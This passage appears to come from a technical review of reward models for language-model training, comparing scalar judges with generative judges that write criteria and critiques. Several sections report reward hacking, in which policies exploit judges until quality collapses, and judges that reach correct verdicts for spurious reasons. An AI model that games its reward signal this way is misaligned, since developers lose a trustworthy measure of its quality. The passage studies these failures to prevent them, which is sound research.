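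In *RRC*, the generative judge was much better than the scalar judge at ranking fixed responses, but its advantage was only marginal when both judges supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. The researchers' explanation is that a generative judge usually learns to say which response is better, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. They had to take that score from the probability of the word that stated the judge's preference, a number the judge had not been trained to make meaningful.

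## What the written criteria and critiques reveal

A verdict shows whether a judge was right, but not how the judge reached it. If the judge also wrote criteria and a critique, researchers can compare them with an expert's, or change part of them and see whether the verdict changes.

### What good criteria are worth

In their preliminary test, Liu and colleagues varied only the criteria. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each pair of responses and scored the pair four times, and the filtered criteria came from the attempts whose scores agreed with the label. The researchers later added DeepSeek-GRM-27B to the comparison. The table gives accuracy on Chat Hard, the difficult chat part of Reward Bench, and IFEval, the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness.

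| Judge | Source of the criteria | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, filtered with the labels | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-27B | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o, filtered with the labels | 68.0% | 57.3% |
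| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 78.3% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | GPT-4o, filtered with the labels | 77.0% | 58.5% |

The filtered criteria helped both GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, but the filter requires labels, which new responses don't have. Even with filtered criteria, GPT-4o chose the wrong response in 22% of the Chat Hard pairs. For some of those pairs, all four attempts may have failed, leaving no good criteria to keep. Still, a gain of 1.7 points suggests that a correct verdict depends on more than the criteria.

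Criteria from DeepSeek-GRM-27B helped GPT-4o slightly more than the filtered criteria did, although DeepSeek-GRM-27B wrote them without seeing the labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that its criteria are robust and transfer to other models. However, DeepSeek-GRM-27B writes its criteria after reading the responses, so they can hint at which response it prefers. If one response rambles and the list includes "avoids repetition", GPT-4o gets a clue that DeepSeek-GRM-27B prefers the other response, as well as a standard for judging both. Chat Hard also has only a few hundred pairs, so a 2-point gain is about ten verdicts.

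The last two rows compare a judge using its own criteria with the same judge using good criteria from elsewhere, which few experiments do. DeepSeek-GRM-27B was 1.3 points more accurate with its own criteria on both sets. This small margin may only mean that the judge was trained to use criteria in its own style.

Removing the criteria-writing step from DeepSeek-GRM-27B lowered its average over the four main benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5, with a drop of 4.0 points on Reward Bench and just under 2 on each of the others. The criteria did little to increase the gain from voting. Compared with a single most-likely judgement, eight votes added 0.7 points with criteria and 0.5 without. The difference should be larger if varied criteria gave the vote a much wider range of perspectives.

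### Where a judgement can fail

Liu and colleagues read ten randomly chosen wrong judgements from each benchmark to see why DeepSeek-GRM-27B made mistakes, and sorted them into four classes. They mostly blame the critiques. The judge struggled with very complex responses and with tasks such as counting and pattern matching, and it sometimes lacked expert knowledge. The criteria were correct in most cases, although the weights given to them sometimes led to the wrong result. In a few cases, the person reading the judgements disagreed with the benchmark's label. Ten cases per benchmark are too few to estimate how common these faults are.

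A judgement can fail at any of five steps. Suppose someone asks for a walking tour for their elderly parents.

- The judge may leave out a criterion that matters, such as rest breaks.
- It may include rest breaks but give them 5% of the weight and vivid descriptions 50%.
- A response may influence the criteria. If one response has a long passage on the history of the cathedral, the judge may add "historical depth" to its list, although nobody asked for it.
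- The critique may ignore a criterion or misapply it, for instance by crediting a response with rest breaks that it doesn't contain.
- The score may ignore the critique. The judge may note that the route has 300 steps and no benches, and still give it an 8.

A policy can hack the reward by exploiting either the first fault or the last, and better criteria would fix only the first of these.

### Missing criteria

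*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for missing criteria. It contains 1,147 response pairs built from existing preference data. For each prompt, two annotators separately wrote criteria as yes-or-no questions, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, usually into four to six questions. The annotators did not see the responses, so the responses couldn't influence the criteria.

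The researchers then used the same prompts and text-generation settings to compare judges without criteria, with criteria the judge wrote from the prompt, and with the human criteria. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human criteria than with their own. More compute at scoring time kept improving results with the human criteria, but soon stopped helping with the judges' own.

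Zhang and colleagues found that models can check explicit instructions well but often miss requirements that a prompt only implies. In one of their examples, a user asks for a walking tour, and an expert would look for rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentioned neither. In another, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents implies avoiding jargon.

The 27-point gap applies to unusually hard cases. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, and for pairs on which judge models reasoned badly. Scalar and generative reward models without criteria scored about 44% to 50%, where guessing would score 50%. Judges designed to use criteria scored about 58% with criteria they wrote themselves, so even incomplete lists seem to have given some protection against misleading style.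 But these judges also differed from the others in design, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain.

This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the criteria were mostly right and the critiques were at fault. The discrepancy may partly arise because a person reading a list of sensible criteria can easily overlook what is missing, whereas comparing the list with an expert's exposes the omissions. The criteria are also written at different stages. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes a version of the self-written condition in which the judge writes four to seven questions from the prompt alone before reading the responses. DeepSeek-GRM-27B reads the responses first, which may help it identify what to check.

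None of these studies measured how often the responses influence the criteria. A researcher could have the same judge write one list of criteria before seeing the responses and another afterwards, then check whether the second list favours whichever response makes the better first impression.

Missing or different criteria also change how responses rank. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares scores based on model-written and human-written criteria for the same queries. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.33 to 0.55 and was highest when the model could consult human-written criteria for similar queries. Fine-tuning a model on human-written criteria made its criteria resemble them in wording, but the resulting scores agreed less with the human-based scores than those from a model that had only seen a few examples. Some methods came within 5%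 of the average human-based score but ranked individual items quite differently. A developer who checked only the average would miss these ranking differences, which matter because a policy learns from the differences between responses.

### From criterion to verdict

Judges are better at applying good criteria than at writing them. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional questions, uses criteria written by experts. Language models and experts marked whether responses to 101 tasks met each criterion, and their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each scored about 0.60 with the experts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.54, and the experts scored 0.59 with each other. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were therefore about as reliable as a second expert on these tasks.

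A consistent bias is still possible at that level of agreement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language-model judges agreed with human experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts considered a criterion unmet, but less often when the experts considered it met. The paper suggests that the models are stricter about partly fulfilled criteria. This strictness cancels out in GRPO if it affects all responses equally, but if it denies credit for partial improvements, the policy gets no reward for making them.

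In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a judge uses the criterion. They used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. First, they trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the response. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The high accuracy need not reflect a fault in the judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and the classifier may have learned which ones.

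They then ran two experiments that avoid this problem. In the first, another model wrote two responses to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The researchers checked the pairs by hand. Over 493 pairs, the judge gave these verdicts:

| Response meant to satisfy | Response meant to violate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 37.7% |
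| Rejected | Accepted | 17.8% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 21.7% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 22.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would get 25% of the pairs right, so this judge was only somewhat better than chance. Some of the errors may come from ambiguous criteria or from responses that didn't do what the researchers intended.

The second experiment kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. In 82.4% and 64.7% of all cases, it rejected the response under both versions, which can be correct. For example, if one version requires a safe dose and the other an unsafe dose, a response that gives no dose meets neither. The judge accepted the response under both versions, which is much harder to justify, in only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases.

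The first experiment is therefore the better evidence that a judge can fail to apply a criterion in its context. Bagaria and colleagues tested a single 7-billion-parameter model with no special training as a judge, and the *PRBench* results suggest that stronger models do considerably better.

### From critique to score

In its first judgement of the JavaScript task, DeepSeek-GRM-27B gave scores that didn't follow from its critique. It wrote that both functions miscalculated the sequence, but still gave each of them 8 out of 10.

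Researchers can measure how often a model's stated reasons fail to determine its decision by changing the input so that those reasons no longer apply, then asking again. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for a different task, matching patients to clinical trials. When a language model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record to remove the reasons the model gave. For example, if the model rejects someone for being too young and taking a certain drug, it should accept an edited record in which the patient is older and has stopped the drug.

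The models changed their decision in only 48.9% to 65.0% of the cases where a separate model had accepted the edit as valid. Asking for a full list of the changes needed for eligibility didn't ensure that the listed reasons determined the decision. The checking model can make mistakes, and a patient may have been ineligible for another reason that the first answer left out. In that case the listed reasons were incomplete rather than irrelevant, but a developer who relied on them would still misunderstand the decision.

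To run the same experiment on a reward model, one would correct the fault described in a critique and check whether the score rises. If it doesn't, the critique is a poor guide to what the policy is learning from that reward model.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Checking a judge's reasons may reveal problems that its accuracy does not show. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a larger model specially trained as a judge. Their accuracies were almost the same: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3 (a set of human preferences with written comments), 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE Preference.

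The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of chat, science, code and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Padding is unlikely to fully explain the collapse, because the setup gave the lowest reward to any answer much longer than a reference answer.

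Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often reached correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their example, someone says a presentation went terribly. One response is kind and practical, while the other is clinical and tells the person to practise more. The judge correctly picks the kind response, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write more bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

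"Spurious correctness" is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference for each label. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of human raters. For the other two benchmarks, it was given the correct label and explained why that response was better. Gemini-3-Pro also served as the "meta-judge", which picked out the decisive points in the reference and checked whether the judge's explanation named them. A vague remark that one response is more detailed counts as a mismatch.

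| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-based version | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RM-R1, Qwen-based version | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with long reasoning | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without it | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5, with long reasoning | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |

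RM-R1 judges write their own rubrics for chat queries, but the two tested still gave mismatched reasons for between 18% and 51% of their correct verdicts. The rate depended heavily on the base model, so writing criteria doesn't by itself ensure sound reasons. Long reasoning usually lowered the rate, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The meta-judge is the weakest part of this method. The researchers compared it with human annotators on only 53 cases, all from HelpSteer3 and all judged by Qwen3-14B. It did well on these, with an F1 score of 0.90 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But this is weak evidence for its accuracy on the other two benchmarks, where Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference reasons after seeing the answer. A preference can have more than one good reason, and a judge that gives a different valid one would count as spurious. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest spurious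 rates of any judge tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, which is unsurprising because it both wrote the references and marked the answers.

A matching explanation also doesn't prove that the judge used it. The method compares two texts and doesn't intervene on either, so a judge could write good reasons while its verdict depends on formatting.

### Training a judge on its reasons

Lai and colleagues next trained judges in two ways. One version received a reward whenever its verdict was correct, much as in SPCT, while the other also had to give reasons that matched the reference. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, checked the reasons because Gemini-3-Pro was too expensive to use throughout training.

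Training on verdicts alone made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9% there and by about 9 points on each of the other two benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter judge changed little. These results support the concern that rewarding correct verdicts can teach a judge to rely on shortcuts, though not in every case. Rewarding good reasons lowered spurious correctness for both sizes on all three benchmarks.

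The researchers then used each judge to train the same policy. The next table averages the published scores on five tests with checkable answers, covering maths, science, code and instruction following, and on three chat tests graded by language models.

| Judge used to train the policy | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | Five checkable tests | Three chat tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
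| None (the policy before training) | | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 45.8% | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 44.6% | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 34.6% | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 40.0% | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 46.9% | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 29.2% | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

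At both sizes, the judge trained on reasons produced the best policy overall, but no judge raised the policy's average on the checkable tests. All the net improvement came from the chat tests, which are graded by language models that may share some of the judges' preferences. Compared with training on verdicts alone, training on reasons reduced the losses on the checkable tests by 1.7 points for the smaller judge and 1.2 for the larger.

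Lai and colleagues also argue that checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts predicts training results much better than accuracy does. The rate at which a judge got both right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' average scores, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B, which had good accuracy but gave poor reasons, and the policy trained against it collapsed. Without it, correlations recalculated from the other six judges' published scores are about 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Checking reasons still looks more informative, but with only six judges the remaining difference could easily be chance. RRM-32B also differed from Qwen3-14B in size and training, so its poor reasons may not explain the collapse.

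## Experiments that train a policy against each kind of judge

The most direct test of which judge is easier to exploit is to train a policy against each one and track the policy's quality with a reference evaluator. *R-Align* did this for generative judges only. Earlier experiments on scalar judges provide the baseline for the newer comparisons.

### How quality rises and falls under a scalar judge

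In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy could be optimised against a scalar judge before the judge's scores became unreliable. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all on labels from the same larger reference evaluator.

Two short formulas describe how the reference score rises and then falls. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling,

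reference score = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

reference score = d(α − β log d).

The original policy has a score of zero. The coefficient α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimization then lowers it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at a score of 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4 the score is back to zero, and beyond that point the judge's choices are worse than a random response from the original policy. Halving β would move the peak to d = 4 and double its height to 2. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β delays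 over-optimization there too.

A judge that is harder to exploit should therefore have a smaller β. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. More training data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

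Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose that the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Choosing responses with higher proxy scores then still raises true quality, by a share of the proxy's gain equal to

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, a 2-point gain in the proxy brings 1 point of real improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

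They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. Policy changes unrelated to the reward also add to KL divergence, so two judges are comparable at equal KL divergence only if the same method optimized both policies.

Scalar models have improved since 2022, so a plain Bradley-Terry model is no longer a strong baseline for comparison with a generative judge. Developers can use the average or lowest score from several reward models, although Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. InfoRM (2024) trains a reward model to discard information about the response that doesn't help predict preferences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes a network with two outputs, a Bradley-Terry score and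 separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. When the researchers trained policies against an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the reference score rose slowly and then fell. Under the jointly trained model it kept rising, even when only the Bradley-Terry output supplied the reward. Explicit criteria can apparently help a judge that writes no text, though this judge was also trained on human ratings that the ordinary model didn't have. With a stronger base model and prompts unlike the training data, even policies trained against the ordinary model showed no clear reward hacking.

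### A judge trained on written gradings

The clearest result in favour of written judgements comes from Ye and Benton's *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). They wanted to train a policy on the judgement of an expert who has time to grade only a small share of its responses. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each response, considered what score to give, and then gave one from 0 to 100. The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. A second copy of Qwen3-8B judged the stories during training.

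In the first of two baseline runs, the policy trained directly on the expert's scores, and its average score from the expert rose by 39 points. In the second, it trained on gradings from an unmodified Qwen3-8B and gained only about 3 points, or 8% as much, before over-optimization set in. The aim was to recover as much of the 39-point gain as possible with fewer expert gradings.

Ye and Benton trained the judge to reproduce the expert's full gradings, including the critique, the discussion of the score and the score itself. They began with 20,000 gradings of stories from the original policy. After every 800 steps of policy training, they collected 10,000 gradings of the policy's current stories and trained the judge on those too. The policy recovered the whole gap, using about a third as many expert gradings as direct training needed. When they used fewer gradings, with 3,000 at the start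 and 1,500 more every 500 steps, the policy recovered about 80% of the gap.

For comparison, they gave a model a linear head and trained it on the same amount of data to predict the expert's scores, without the critiques. The policy over-optimized against this scalar judge within 200 steps in every round. To see why, they tracked the correlation between the advantages that the judge and the expert assigned to responses to the same prompt. Each update of the scalar judge sharply raised the correlation on the policy's current stories, but it fell again within a few hundred steps. The judge trained on full gradings was much more robust.

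The scalar judge writes nothing before it scores a story, and it also learned from much less information, since a score of 62 doesn't identify flaws such as a clichéd ending or an inconsistent timeline, as a critique can. Writing before scoring might help the judge, or the critiques might have been better training material. Testing these explanations separately would take a third judge, such as one that learns from the critiques but scores stories without writing.

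In another experiment, the researchers tested how much a judge could learn from the critiques alone. They gave Qwen3-8B the expert's feedback on a story, without the score, and had it write its own grading. They discarded any grading that mentioned the feedback and trained the judge on the rest. The policy again recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the judge imitated full gradings of the same number of stories. This resembles hinted sampling in SPCT, but the hint is the expert's reasons instead of the right answer, so the judge has less opportunity to invent a justification.

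The scalar judge was trained on individual scores rather than pairwise preferences, so this experiment doesn't test a Bradley-Terry model. Its Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. The scalar judge used the same training settings as the text judge and had none of the protections found in newer scalar models. The policy was trained without a KL penalty, so it could move far from its starting point.

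Updating the judge during the run also mattered. In a further test, Ye and Benton trained the original policy again, each time against a single fixed version of the text judge. The policy again recovered the full gap with the version from the second or third round, but not with the first version, which had seen only the original policy's stories. Writing critiques was therefore not enough to make the judge reliable on stories unlike its training stories. This matters because developers usually keep the judge fixed throughout a run.

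The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of what updates are worth. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and α and β stay the same, the final score is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Four rounds therefore add 1.39βd to the score of a single round. This benefit grows with β, so updates help most when the judge is easy to exploit. But Ye and Benton also updated the scalar judge regularly, so updates alone can't explain why the text judge did better.

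They repeated the experiment with the text judge on a second task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for research on AI alignment and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. The policy recovered the full gap with a tenth of the expert gradings. They didn't test a scalar judge on this task.

The researchers ran each method only once or twice. With the same data, results varied considerably between random seeds, though less than they varied between methods. A larger problem is that the expert both trained the judges and measured the results. Success therefore means that the policy writes stories Claude rates highly, even where Claude's ratings are mistaken. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually led to mode collapse, where a policy produces much the same output every time, and the researchers had to stop the training by hand. The score that defines the full gap comes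 from a policy trained almost to the point of collapse.

### Giving the judge a rubric instead of training it

Ye and Benton also tried to improve the judge without changing its weights. They showed the expert model ten stories, each with the expert's grading and the weaker judge's, and had it write a rubric to help the judge grade more like the expert. They generated 20 prompts with rubrics, combined the three that produced the best agreement with the expert, and repeated the process whenever the policy over-optimized.

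Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap in story writing, nearly all of it in the first round. In later rounds the judge gave almost every story a score near the maximum, which left little for the policy to learn from. On the research-planning task, rubrics also recovered about 35%, compared with 39% for an ordinary grading prompt.

Rubrics for individual tasks did worse. The expert model wrote a separate rubric for each story topic, based on two to six of its gradings of stories on that topic, but the policy's score hardly rose. Showing the judge the complete gradings for that topic instead of a rubric recovered about 35% of the gap. Neither approach helped with research planning. These runs were at a disadvantage because the researchers didn't search for the best prompts or check for over-optimization during training.

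The failure of these rubrics is evidence against the idea that criteria protect a judge just by being specific to the query. It is weaker evidence about SPCT, because the judge did not write these criteria while reading the responses and was not trained to apply them.

The rubric runs also show how agreement between the judge and the expert can mislead. Suppose that each update makes a response more likely in proportion to its advantage under the judge. To a first approximation, the expert's average score then changes in proportion to

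average of (expert's score × judge's advantage).

This is positive whenever the judge tends to favour the responses that the expert favours, so training should help. In practice, such estimates mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that problems such as incoherence, invented details or excessive length can set in very suddenly. Agreement with the expert was still useful for choosing between similar judges, but it didn't guarantee that the policy would improve.

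### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

In another study of creative writing, written reasoning seemed to make a judge worse for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of generative judge that choose the better of two stories. One only answers A or B, while the other reasons in text first, and neither has to write criteria.

The preferences came from Reddit votes on stories that users had written in response to the same prompt. The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two stories had more votes. This model, which was right for 79% of new pairs, became the reference evaluator. The researchers then used its preferences between the Reddit stories as labels to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the labels, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with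 a reward for each correct verdict.

The policies trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO made the preferred story more likely. To rate the policies, the researchers had the reference evaluator compare their stories and converted the results to Elo scores. These are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

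At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge's lead at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
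| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Only five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the ratings, not variation between runs, because each setting had a single run per judge.

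Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more quality after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. Over-optimization was especially clear in one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501. By step 460, it was rated below a policy trained with an unmodified version of the same judge.

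Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. More training made the judge more accurate, but the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

Larger policies peaked sooner under a reasoning judge, possibly because they find a judge's weaknesses faster. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, but the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Gao and colleagues did not see this pattern, but they tested only two policy sizes and compared them by KL divergence, not by training steps.

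The size of the judge mattered about as much as whether it reasoned. Across the 16 runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, based on the five best ratings in each run. Answer-only judges had an average advantage of 107 points on the same measure. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best reasoning judge (8 billion parameters) did slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge.

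### Whether the answer-only judges were really better

The reference evaluator may have favoured the answer-only judges, because it was itself an answer-only model and came from the same Qwen3 family as all the judges. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original models' preferences when they score unfamiliar stories. If answer-only models share such preferences, a policy that scores well with an answer-only judge would also score well with the reference evaluator, whether or not its stories are good. The researchers didn't test this.

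They did have a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from the best point of each run in two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, with 17 of 40 in the setting with the smaller judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with the larger ones. These results don't confirm the large advantage in the main ratings, but 80 comparisons are too few to settle the question, and the second evaluator was also an answer-only Qwen3 model.

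The stories are another reason for doubt. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's best point opened with the same line. Someone reading through the stories would soon notice this, but an evaluator that compares two at a time can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way. Some of the high ratings may come from a formula that both the judge and the reference evaluator favor.

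The answer-only judges were also trained to imitate labels, while the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It doesn't include a scalar model either.

Ye and Benton's text judge and these reasoning judges learned to write in very different ways, which may explain the conflicting results. The text judge imitated an expert's critiques, so its training covered the reasons for a score as well as the score. The reasoning judges were rewarded for the right verdict, whatever their reasons, and *R-Align* found that such training can make a judge's reasons worse. SPCT combines the two approaches, first training the judge to imitate a larger model's judgements and then rewarding only its scores.

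If this explanation is correct, whether the judge learns good reasons matters more than whether it writes at all. However, imitation works only if the teacher is good at the task. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning of an unmodified 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% when trained with GRPO. They didn't use the imitating judge to train a policy.

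### Turning comparisons into rewards

*RRC* includes a Bradley-Terry model in its comparison and attributes part of the problem with generative judges to how developers extract a reward from them. The researchers trained both kinds of judge on the same 40,500 human preferences from HelpSteer3. They also trained the generative judges, but not the Bradley-Terry models, on the raters' written explanations. They then used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO.

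When a judge can only compare responses, developers commonly get a separate reward for each new response by having the judge compare it with the policy's most likely response. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to the word that names the new response as the winner.

When the judge reasons first, the probability of its verdict word is a poor measure of how much better one response is. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge writes that word, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related test, the researchers trained a generative judge to rate single responses, and only 11.7% of the probabilities behind its ratings were between 0.1 and 0.9.

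Suppose four responses, from best to worst, receive rewards of 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.02. Under GRPO, their advantages are about +1.01, +0.99, −0.99 and −1.01. The policy learns to prefer the first two to the last two, but learns almost nothing about which of the first two is better.

*RRC* addresses this by using only the judge's choices and counting wins. In one version, the judge compares every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt, and each response earns 0.1 per win. The four responses above would earn 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, giving advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. When the judge's choices form a cycle, a further step looks for the ranking that conflicts with the fewest of them.

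Counting wins gives four nearly identical responses the same evenly spaced rewards as four very different ones, as long as the judge's choices are consistent. The second version partly avoids this problem by comparing each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses, which a reference policy writes in advance. Two responses that beat the same number of anchors get the same reward. Once every response beats all the anchors, the rewards are equal and the policy stops learning from that prompt, which limits both improvement and reward hacking.

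The table gives results for judges with 8 billion parameters and a policy that reasons before it responds. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 2 measure how often GPT-5 preferred the policy's response to one from an older GPT-4 model. A language model also grades the responses on WildBench. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and MATH-500 tests maths with checkable answers.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
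|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before this training) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative judge, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative judge without reasoning, probability | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Generative judge, wins against other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
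| Generative judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

With probabilities as rewards, the reasoning judge beat the Bradley-Terry model on two benchmarks and lost on three. Removing the reasoning made little difference, though four of the five scores rose slightly. As in the study by Raychev and colleagues, the policy did not clearly benefit from having the judge write text before its verdict.

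With wins as rewards, the generative judge did better than the Bradley-Terry model on every benchmark. On the knowledge test, which no language model grades, the anchors kept the policy's score at its original level, while the other three rewards lowered it. The general pattern was similar with 3-billion-parameter judges and with a Qwen policy.

Counting wins takes many more comparisons, but the extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. In a test with 3-billion-parameter judges, the researchers gave the probability method the same number of judgements. It scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4 for wins against other responses and 35.8 for anchors. The averaging resembles BTPO, except that BTPO trains its judge to make the average meaningful. With 8-billion-parameter judges, a full run took 8.2 hours with the Bradley-Terry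 model and 10.6 hours with anchors.

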